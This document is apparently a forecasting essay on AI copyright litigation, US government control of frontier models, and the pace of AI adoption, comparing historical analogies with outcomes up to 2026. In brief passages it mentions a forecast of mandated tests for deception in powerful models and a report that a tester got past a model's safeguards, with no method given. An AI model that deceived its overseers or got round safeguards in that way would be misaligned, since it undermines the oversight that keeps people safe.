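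Dilution is easiest to see in music streaming, where services divide a pool of money according to each owner's share of plays. Suppose the pool is $4 million and listeners play licensed songs a billion times, so each play earns 0.4 cents. If AI-made tracks attract another 250 million plays and the pool stays the same, each play earns 0.32 cents. Musicians lose a fifth of their income from the pool although people listen to them as much as before. Owners can avoid this if their contracts exclude AI tracks from the count, but someone must then decide how much AI use is enough to exclude a song.

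So far, AI-made music has grown much more as a share of supply than of listening. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that AI-made tracks were about a third of its new uploads but only about 0.5% of plays. At that level, dilution costs other musicians about 0.5% of their streaming income.

### The "Napster moment"

Anthropic settled the authors' remaining claims over the pirated library for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. The payment per book is four times the statutory minimum of $750, but a jury that found the infringement wilful could have awarded up to $72 billion in total. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026.

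A *New York Times* report called the settlement generative AI's Napster moment. Annemarie Bridy, Google's senior copyright counsel, told the same panel as Rosenbloum that this was a good sound bite but a poor metaphor. She pointed out that Alsup had found the training itself to be fair use, and that Anthropic paid because of its library of copies. She also gave three differences between the technologies:

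- file sharing never had a convincing fair use defence, while she thinks AI training has a strong one;
- file sharing moved existing songs around, while AI helps people make new ones;
- file sharing had one narrow use, while AI is a platform for thousands of applications.

Bridy was working on Google's defence in AI lawsuits, and her first difference assumes the answer to the question those suits raise. The second helps AI companies show that their use has a new purpose, but copyright owners say the same new songs dilute the market for their work. The third is the most useful for forecasting, because one injunction shut down Napster everywhere, while a ruling about novels may not decide what happens to image or music generators.

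Howie Singer, a former Warner Music executive who now advises the RIAA on AI, replied that record companies had lost a series of file-sharing cases before the Supreme Court ruled in Grokster. Bridy answered that they had beaten Napster immediately. Both were right, so two trial rulings from 2025 may not predict the final ruling.

In March 2024, Lyons made a more careful prediction based on Napster. He wrote that it was far too early to say who would win the *New York Times* suit, but that litigation over journalism might well end in payments to copyright owners, just as streaming had replaced file sharing. He also expected existing AI tools to get worse before they got better, as developers adjusted to the law. Some payments have since been made, but the tools improved throughout.

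The precedent has worked best in music itself. In June 2024, the three major record companies sued Udio and Suno, which generate songs from written requests. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Udio soon stopped users from downloading the songs they made, which turned an open service into a controlled one. Warner settled with both companies the next month. The Copyright Alliance's brief also cites major labels' licensing deals with the AI music company Klay, and Universal's and Warner's partnerships with Stability AI. Universal formed another partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia in January 2026.

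Three companies own most of the recordings an AI music firm would want, so a firm can clear most of its legal risk in a few negotiations. Licensing songs is harder, because the record companies and the music publishers each control a separate copyright and seldom agree on how to split the money. Rosenbloum said CDs, downloads and streaming services had all got around this problem because the compulsory licence that began with piano rolls covered the publishers' side. That licence does not cover AI training. The player piano is therefore also a legal precedent for a new compulsory licence, but Congress would have to create it.

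### The ROSS ruling

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the AI company, ROSS Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. ROSS had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It competed with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each opinion.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how ROSS used Westlaw's headnotes. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Its drafters based thousands of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS then trained its system on the memos. The trial judge found that ROSS had copied 2,243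 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

ROSS's customers saw only court opinions, which are not protected by copyright. A forecaster who relied on what the public could see, as in the Google Books case, would have expected ROSS to win. It lost because it aimed to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the company's headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

Mills read the decision as a rule that training is not fair use when a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court's summary was narrower. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system was not generative. Even so, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

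### The suits against OpenAI, and two European rulings

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had not settled the wider question by 5 November 2026. The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Stein. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. The courts combined these and similar suits in April 2025. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide on fair use without a trial. Sag says that Stein's ruling will be the first on the question within the Second Circuit and the first anywhere on the claims of news publishers.

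The news publishers have evidence that the Californian authors lacked. Bridy acknowledged that some of the publishers complain about the systems' output as well as their training. Sag, by contrast, considers market dilution "a losing theory" that nobody could prove for a particular book. But he accepts that a court could find harm when an AI company uses what it extracted from a source to build a direct substitute for it.

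*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Publishers, record companies and screenwriters backed the plaintiffs, while library associations, technology groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation backed OpenAI. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are asserting claims over 10.8 million works. If every work qualified for statutory damages, a defeat on all of them would cost $8.1 billion at the statutory minimum.

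Judges in Munich and London reached nearly opposite answers in November 2025 on whether an AI model contains copies of its training material. In a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, the Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and that this was unlawful copying that the European Union's exception for text and data mining did not excuse. In London, Getty Images lost its main remaining copyright claim against Stability AI because the judge found that the company's image generator did not store the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. Both were first-instance rulings that a higher court could change.

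| Forecast | Outcome addressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies, from Google Books: training is fair use | Law | Not yet decided; courts have ruled both ways |
| Lyons, 2024, from Napster: litigation may end in payments | Incumbents | Partly right; Anthropic paid for piracy, not training |
| Lyons, 2024: AI tools will get worse before they get better | Technology | Wrong |
| Chhabria, 2025: dilution will often make unlicensed training illegal | Law | Not yet decided |
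| Slater and Sinnreich, 2025: a flood need not sink existing work | Incumbents | Not yet decided |

### How long the law takes to settle

Precedent can also suggest when these disputes will end. *How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up* (Rosenblatt and Singer, 2026) measures the legal settlement time of six technologies that disrupted the music business. This is the time from when a technology became a mass medium for music, which could be years after its invention, to the last court decision or statute that meaningfully changed the law for that technology.

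| Technology | Start | Last legal change | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Mass production, 1901 | Sound Recording Act, 1971 | 70 |
| Radio | National networks, 1924 | Digital performance right, 1995 | 71 |
| Home taping | Cassettes, 1966 | *Sony v. Universal*, 1984 | 18 |
| Digital files | Napster, 1999 | *Capitol v. MP3tunes*, 2011 | 12 |
| On-demand streaming | First licensed services, 2001 | Music Modernization Act, 2018 | 17 |
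| User uploads | YouTube, 2005 | *Viacom v. YouTube*, 2013 | 8 |

"Settled" here means only that the law stopped changing, whether or not anyone was satisfied, and Rosenblatt and Singer ignore bills that failed. Record companies, for example, still object to how little YouTube pays them, and Congress rejected their proposals to change the law. Businesses also did not wait for the law to settle. Spotify entered the United States seven years before the statute that ended the streaming dispute.

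Rosenblatt and Singer date the current AI boom from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Adding their settlement times to that date gives very different forecasts, depending on which technologies one includes.

| Reference class | Typical time | Law settles |
|---|---|---|
| All six, median | 17.5 years | 2040 |
| All six, mean | 32.7 years | 2055 |
| The four since cassettes, median | 14.5 years | 2037 |
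| The three internet-era cases, median | 12 years | 2034 |
| The three that a court settled, median | 12 years | 2034 |
| The three that Congress settled, median | 70 years | 2092 |
| The shortest | 8 years | 2030 |

The internet-era cases seem the most natural comparison, since disputes have generally been resolved faster over time and AI companies also distribute their products online. But there are only three, and Rosenblatt and Singer warn against drawing conclusions from so few. They also give a reason to expect AI disputes to take longer. Copyright owners often stopped pressing for new law because their revenue had moved to a newer format, as it did from cassettes to CDs and from downloads to streaming. If nothing replaces generative AI soon, its disputes will have to end through rulings and deals.

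The choice of final event affects the forecast as much as the choice of reference class. Rosenblatt had earlier used the closure of LimeWire in 2010 as the end point for file sharing, which gives 11 years. Ending with Vimeo's appeal victory of January 2025, the last ruling on user uploads, would raise the time for user uploads from 8 years to 20. The Supreme Court's Cox decision of March 2026 changed the law on liability for file sharing, so counting it would raise the file-sharing time from 12 years to 27. With both changes, the internet-era median becomes 20 years and the forecast moves from 2034 to 2042. The end date would also differ in Europe, where the EU changed the rules for upload services in 2019, 14 years after YouTube's launch, and its members finished adopting them in 2024, 19 years after the launch.

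The forecast also depends on the legal question. The law on records took 70 years to settle because Congress was slow to give recordings their own copyright. Whether record makers had to pay composers was settled in only eight years, from 1901 to the Copyright Act of 1909. Similarly, American law could settle whether training is fair use long before it settles who owns a song that a person and a machine made together.

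Rosenblatt and Singer decline to make "any sort of prediction at all" about legislation. They describe legal change as the result of particular events, such as lawsuits, settlements and lobbying, and the history they recount supports their caution. Congress dropped two anti-piracy bills in 2012 after technology companies and their users protested, and later proposals to make websites filter uploads also failed. But three of the six settlement times ended with an Act of Congress, so using them to forecast a date also means guessing about legislation.

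The length of past court cases provides a useful check on forecasts about generative AI litigation. The Authors Guild sued Google in September 2005, and the Supreme Court ended that case ten years and seven months later. If the Guild's suit against OpenAI took as long, it would end in April 2034. The ROSS case has already lasted more than six years, and the appeal covered only part of it.

The law had settled for one of the six technologies within 8 years, two within 12 and four within 18. Among the three internet-era technologies, it had settled for one within 8 years, two within 12 and all three within 18. None of the six had settled law within four years, the time that has passed since ChatGPT's release, so the present uncertainty is no reason to expect an unusually long wait. A forecast between the rates for the two groups, lowered slightly because later rulings have reopened questions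 that seemed closed, would put the chance that American copyright law on generative AI has settled at about 15% by the end of 2030, 45% by the end of 2034 and 75% by the end of 2040. These forecasts could be checked only some years after each date, because a legal change can be recognised as the last only after some years without another.

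## Government control of advanced AI

On a Friday evening in June 2026, the US government removed two of the most advanced AI models from the market. Forecasts of government policy on AI had mostly drawn on analogies with nuclear technology, the internet, and licensed industries such as medicines and aviation.

### Three precedents at one hearing

Analogies to nuclear technology, social media and medicine all came up at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent for regulating AI, according to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had the same choice with AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a safety review like the one medicines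 go through before they reach the public, and Altman suggested an agency that would license the most capable systems.

Altman and Marcus were making proposals, which can't be scored as predictions, but each historical analogy implied a different future. If AI followed the path of nuclear technology, governments would take control of it and eventually negotiate treaties. If it followed the internet, Congress would leave the industry largely alone for decades. If it followed medicines, developers would need permission to release a model, and that requirement would probably come after an early product had killed people.

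Other people made forecasts that can be checked. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (November 2023), Barnett predicted that society would adopt broad safety rules as powerful systems spread, "just as we have done for many previous technologies". In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and predicted that the US government would have some form of project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

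### What writers borrow from nuclear history

The nuclear comparison has the largest literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by the problem they address.

| Problem | What the writers borrow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a new technology early | Scientific secrecy; international ownership | Spies defeated the secrecy, and the Soviet Union rejected the ownership plan |
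| Rivalry between great powers | Deterrence; control of essential materials | AI has thousands of civilian uses, whereas a bomb has one |
| International institutions | Inspectors and shared safety standards, as at the IAEA | Software is harder to find and measure than uranium |
| Safety at home | Risk limits, a strong regulator, liability and accident reports | Models are opaque, and private companies hold most of the information |

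The lessons from the 1940s come mostly from failures. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers could not rely on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety research, because rivals would be close behind. After the war, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which every country would hand its dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead.

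In 2025, Boudreaux and colleagues compared this plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. They inferred that a similar agreement on AI was unlikely until the major powers shared an idea of what stability would mean. No such agreement exists, so the forecast has held so far.

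Several writers compare the role of advanced computer chips in AI to that of uranium in nuclear technology. A few firms make the chips and inspectors can count them, which is not true of data or algorithms. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect than hidden uranium. Once someone releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, whereas nuclear material cannot be copied.

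Hatz defends the comparison against critics who list such differences. She argues that people can take from nuclear history a vocabulary for rivalry and warnings about what will fail, and can use it to make radical proposals respectable, even if the two technologies are not closely alike. This is a good reason to read nuclear history but a weak reason to forecast from it, because a comparison that only suggests ideas can never turn out wrong. The warnings are an exception, because each is a prediction that some arrangement will fail.

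Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, is more cautious about using the agency as a model. It took more than a decade after the Second World War to establish the agency. President Eisenhower proposed it partly to make nuclear development look legitimate and to shape the new world order, and its controls were the ones states would accept, not the most foolproof available.

### Rules that follow a disaster

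Barnett did not name his "many previous technologies". The cases people usually mention suggest that Congress moves fast after a sudden, visible disaster and slowly otherwise.

| What happened | Federal law that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A poisonous liquid medicine killed about 100 Americans, 1937 | Makers must show that a new drug is safe, 1938 | 1 year |
| Atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Government takes over nuclear technology, 1946 | 1 year |
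| Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, 1956 | A new federal aviation agency, 1958 | 2 years |
| Thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly in Europe, 1961 | Makers must also show that a drug works, 1962 | 1 year |
| The Surgeon General reported that smoking causes cancer, 1964 | Federal drug regulator gains power over tobacco, 2009 | 45 years |

These cases are on the list because a law followed. The 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused Facebook data led to hearings but no general privacy law, and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill led to no new statute on drilling safety. Adding those two lowers the share of cases in which Congress acted within two years from four in five to four in seven. Licensing can also come without a disaster. American pilots have needed federal licences since the 1920s, when the aviation industry asked for regulation.

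Barnett thought that governments might regulate AI without a disaster to prompt them. He disagreed with the common assumption among people worried about AI that the public would hardly react to its dangers. His example of that assumption was a 2022 scenario by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which the public forgets serious AI incidents as quickly as an oil spill. Barnett estimated a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models, such as examining their inner workings or questioning altered copies. His Brier score will be between 0.01 and 0.16 if that happens, and between 0.36 and 0.81 if it does not.

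### The case against AI analogies

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives a typical argument that governments should regulate AI because it might do more harm than good, like cigarettes, which they already regulate. Used as a forecast, the same comparison would suggest that regulation will take 45 years.

Barnett objects to most of the analogies people use to argue about AI risk. *Analogy Bank* cites his warning that an audience may mistake an illustration for evidence. A milder version of this objection applies to his own forecast, because readers cannot check a precedent made up of unnamed technologies.

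Other critics have attacked particular comparisons. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) accepts that "stochastic parrot", a phrase for a system that strings words together by probability, describes what developers train a language model to do. But the phrase does not describe what the trained model can do, and it would have given a government no reason to test models for hacking ability. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* notes that there are mandatory standards for reporting diseases and handling pathogens, but no equivalents for AI. People who use the comparison may therefore assume protections that do not exist.

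A comparison can also influence the outcome it is supposed to predict. Matthijs Maas's survey of AI metaphors for the Institute for Law & AI lists the policies that each one favours. Calling AI a product leads to product safety law, which pays little attention to dangers during development. Calling it a strategic asset, like a nuclear weapon, draws attention to races between states. Maas also describes how the US military spent years calling the internet "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea, which helped to justify creating a separate Cyber Command. The effect has limits. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing more often than those who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups preferred policing.

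The usual reply to these critics is that forecasters should use reference classes, but someone still has to choose the cases. Deciding whether the oil spill and the Facebook scandal belong with thalidomide takes judgement, and that decision changed the base rate above by more than 20 percentage points.

### What governments did

The European Union moved first with its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and adapts Europe's approach to regulating product safety. The rules for companies that make general-purpose models took effect a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The rules for AI inside products that already need safety approval would start in August 2028. The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, as airlines and nuclear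 plants do, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that it defines a serious incident only for complete AI systems, not for the models inside them.

In the United States, Barnett had cited President Biden's 2023 order on AI as a sign that regulation was coming, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. States filled some of the gap with laws such as California's SB 53, which became law in 2025 and requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety practices and report critical incidents.

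The federal government then tried to limit state AI laws. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. But by June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, members of both parties had drafted a bill to suspend some state AI laws temporarily, and the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Such bills often exempt "generally applicable" laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, California's SB 53 would probably not qualify for this exemption, because it singles out AI companies.

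### Early access, and an order to Anthropic

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they released a model to other trusted partners. Officials had drafted a 90-day period but shortened it after companies objected, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Section 3(c) ruled out using the order to create mandatory licensing.

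Commentators disagreed about what this meant. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* read section 3(c) as rejecting an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but noted that the government was building the measuring tool such an agency would need. Just Security, a law and policy site, expected courts to block any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. An analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory in practice.

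On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thought the department had probably sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

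The legal basis was uncertain. Using software on a company's servers from abroad has not traditionally counted as an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to change that. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also found the export rules a poor fit. The facts were disputed too. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

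The department relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on 26 June that events had proved its analyst's forecast correct. Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only".

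### The White House accord and China

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The audits would be internal and external, and the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

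In May 2026, the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argued that China's requirement that companies register public chatbots with the state had become a licensing system. It warned that the US government could end up copying this system if it vetted models before release. The Chinese government has also announced plans for AI legislation.

### Which precedents foresaw which events

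| Event | Source case that pointed to it | What that case missed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Licensing and product safety | Delays before the main rules applied |
| State laws in place of a federal one | Internet; California also acted first on online privacy | The federal campaign against the state laws |
| Early government access to models | Licensing, and nuclear technology for the secrecy | A scheme that was voluntary on paper |
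| The order to Anthropic | Nuclear technology, in part | The use of trade rules, with no disaster beforehand |
| White House accord | Internet, where Washington favoured self-regulation | An administration that had just forced two models off the market |
| China's planned legislation | Licensing | |
| No treaty on advanced AI | Nuclear technology before the 1960s | |

None of the three cases suggested that a government opposed to regulation would control AI companies one at a time. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this approach a "shadow AI policy". A drug company applying for approval knows the standard it must meet and can appeal a refusal, but Anthropic had no published standard to meet in June. The administration had also been in conflict with Anthropic since earlier that year, when it tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", so politics may have influenced the order.

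Encryption was a closer precedent than any of the three. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon, and Netscape had to offer a weaker version of its browser abroad. The government gave up most of these controls in 2000, after years of pressure from companies and privacy campaigners. Forecasters who remembered the internet as unregulated overlooked this episode. They could have used it to anticipate the legal tool that the Commerce Department used in 2026 and the eventual retreat, though not how quickly either would come. Encryption code kept spreading for years despite the controls because people could copy it and pass it on, whereas Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, so one letter was enough to withdraw it.

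Barnett worried less that governments would ignore AI than that they would rush into badly designed rules. His example, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, made it illegal to break a digital lock even when the copying itself was lawful. The analogy proved useful, because the June order had a similar fault. Rozenshtein pointed out that it could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the weakness that worried the government.

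| Forecast | Outcome addressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal, 2023, from social media: Congress may fail to act again | Law | Right so far |
| Barnett, 2023, from many technologies: broad safety rules as AI spreads | Law | Partly right; in Europe and some states, but not from Congress |
| Barnett, 2023, from the 1998 copyright act: hasty, badly designed rules | Law | Partly right; the haste came from officials, not legislators |
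| Barnett, 2023: US tests for deception before 2035 | Law | Not yet decided |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024, from the Manhattan Project: a government AI project by 2028 | Law | Not yet decided |
| Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, from nuclear treaties: no early agreement | Law | Right so far |
| Foundation for American Innovation, June 2026: voluntary testing will become compulsory | Law | Right |
| Just Security, June 2026: courts would block permits without a statute | Law | Not yet decided; Commerce relied on existing export law |

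The Foundation for American Innovation's forecast, which was based on the order itself rather than on an earlier technology, proved right within weeks. Precedent may be more useful for predicting whether Congress will replace these improvised controls with a law. The Fable dispute had no known victims, and without a visible disaster Congress has often taken decades to act. But the White House is already considering binding rules, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The chance that Congress will give the government explicit power to stop the release of an AI model by the end of 2028 is about one in four. A disaster clearly traceable to AI would make this much more likely.

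## The adoption of AI

The effects of AI will depend on how many people and firms use it, how much of their work they use it for, and what governments allow. Forecasters who want a precedent for its adoption usually choose either the personal computer and the internet, or electricity. The first suggests that people will take up AI within a few years, and the second that decades may pass before the economy produces noticeably more. Both could be right, because people could take up AI quickly even if it takes decades to raise output.

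### The dynamo and the computer

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American firms had spent heavily on computers for years, but output per hour was growing slowly. In *The Dynamo & the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) replied that the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, had also spread long before it made the economy more productive. HNN's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* recounts that light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

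David's explanation began with the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked several floors around the engine to keep the shafts short. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors put one where the steam engine had been, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

The large gains from electricity came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order they were used, on a single floor in a lighter and cheaper building, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new factories while the old ones still worked, and few architects or managers knew how to design them. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Their share reached half around 1920, about 40 years after the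 first generating stations, and manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the decade that followed.

David warned that computers were not dynamos, but he correctly predicted that their benefits, like electricity's, would arrive late, after firms had reorganised. American output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and close to 3% a year over the next decade. The faster growth began about 14 years after the IBM PC's launch in 1981, a much shorter delay than electricity's, and ended after about ten years.

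### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the same reasoning to AI. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean minor. They distinguished inventing new methods, such as large language models, from making products, deciding to use them, and spreading them through the economy. AI methods can improve within months, but the later stages depend on how fast people and organisations change. They therefore predicted that the transformative effects would come "on the timescale of decades".

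They called this their median outcome and gave no probabilities, so the forecast cannot have a Brier score. A productivity boom caused by AI before the mid-2030s would still prove them wrong.

They were also sceptical of the comparison with personal computers. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, according to Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference. Buying a computer in the 1980s was also expensive, whereas anyone could use a chatbot for free.

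In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) supported their caution about social forecasts by citing a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo imagined the years to 2026. They called his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but he later conceded that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong, even in direction.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI "transformative" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects, but their four theses give no timescale. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing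 institutions from disruption. They argue that institutions need serious reform to keep doing their job.

### How many people use AI

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) provides the best comparison with computers. In October 1984, the US government's monthly employment survey asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming copied the wording and order of such questions, replaced computers with generative AI, and asked about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each round of their survey. Their respondents come from a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample, so they weight the answers to match the government survey on education, employment and occupation.

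The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* found that 27% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs in 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC, 25% were using computers for their jobs. Counting use at home as well, 39% of adults used generative AI, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years.

The table shows how use has grown since then. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Quality Digest, and the latest come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

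| | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 44.6% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33.3% | 37.4% | 40.5% |

The 2024 figures here are higher than those in the original paper, so the level is uncertain by several points. Workplace use also fell during 2026. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported 40.7% in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026, so August's 40.5% was about the same as nine months earlier. With roughly 3,700 workers in each wave, chance alone would seldom produce a fall of nearly five points. Summer holidays may explain some of the fall, since comparing only the August figures still shows growth.

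Far fewer people use AI regularly than use it at all. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) describes a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, in which half used AI at work, 28% used it at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily. Regular use is growing quickly, though. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

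OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly users of ChatGPT in December 2024, and by 2026 more than a billion people were using AI. The internet took about ten years from its commercial opening in 1995 to reach a billion users. AI had an advantage over the internet because its first users already owned the computers, phones and internet connections they needed.

### When did AI start?

Bick and his co-authors measure adoption from each technology's first mass-market product, which they take to be the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Workplace use of generative AI passed 44% in the May 2026 survey, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. According to the tracker, personal computers took three times as long to reach that level, which implies about 10.5 years.

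The next table repeats the comparison with earlier start dates for AI. Its last two columns show when AI would raise output if it took as long as computers (about 14 years) or electric motors (40 years).

| AI starts with | Years to reach 44% of workers | Speed compared with computers | Output rises, as with computers | Output rises, as with motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 3.5 | 3 times as fast | 2036 | 2062 |
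| Developers' access to OpenAI's GPT-3, June 2020 | 5.9 | 1.8 times as fast | 2034 | 2060 |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition system, 2012 | 13.6 | About a quarter slower | 2026 | 2052 |

Counting from 2012 makes AI's adoption slower than the computer's, but it mixes two definitions of AI. A count from 2012 should include people who used AI in translation, photo search and film recommendations, and they passed 44% long before 2026. Starting in 2020 is more defensible, but the IBM PC was not the first personal computer either, and counting from the Apple II of 1977 would lengthen the computer's time to about 14.7 years. Measured from 2020 and 1977, generative AI's adoption is still about 2.5 times as fast as the computer's. The choice of date matters much more for forecasts of output, where it shifts the answer by a decade and the choice of precedent shifts it by another 26 years.

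### How many firms use it

Every two weeks the Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 American businesses, drawn from a panel of 1.2 million. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that by late 2025 about 10% had. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 18%.

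The newer series has kept rising, from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Use is highest among large firms. Willison (2026) calculated an average of 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. He also found that the Bureau changed the question again on 19 October, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, so later answers may not be comparable.

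Other counts are far higher because they measure something else.

| Source | Share using AI | Who and what it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | 24.6% | All sizes of American employer; any use in the past two weeks |
| Ramp, a payments company, September 2026 | 55.9% | Its own business customers; any payment for AI that month |
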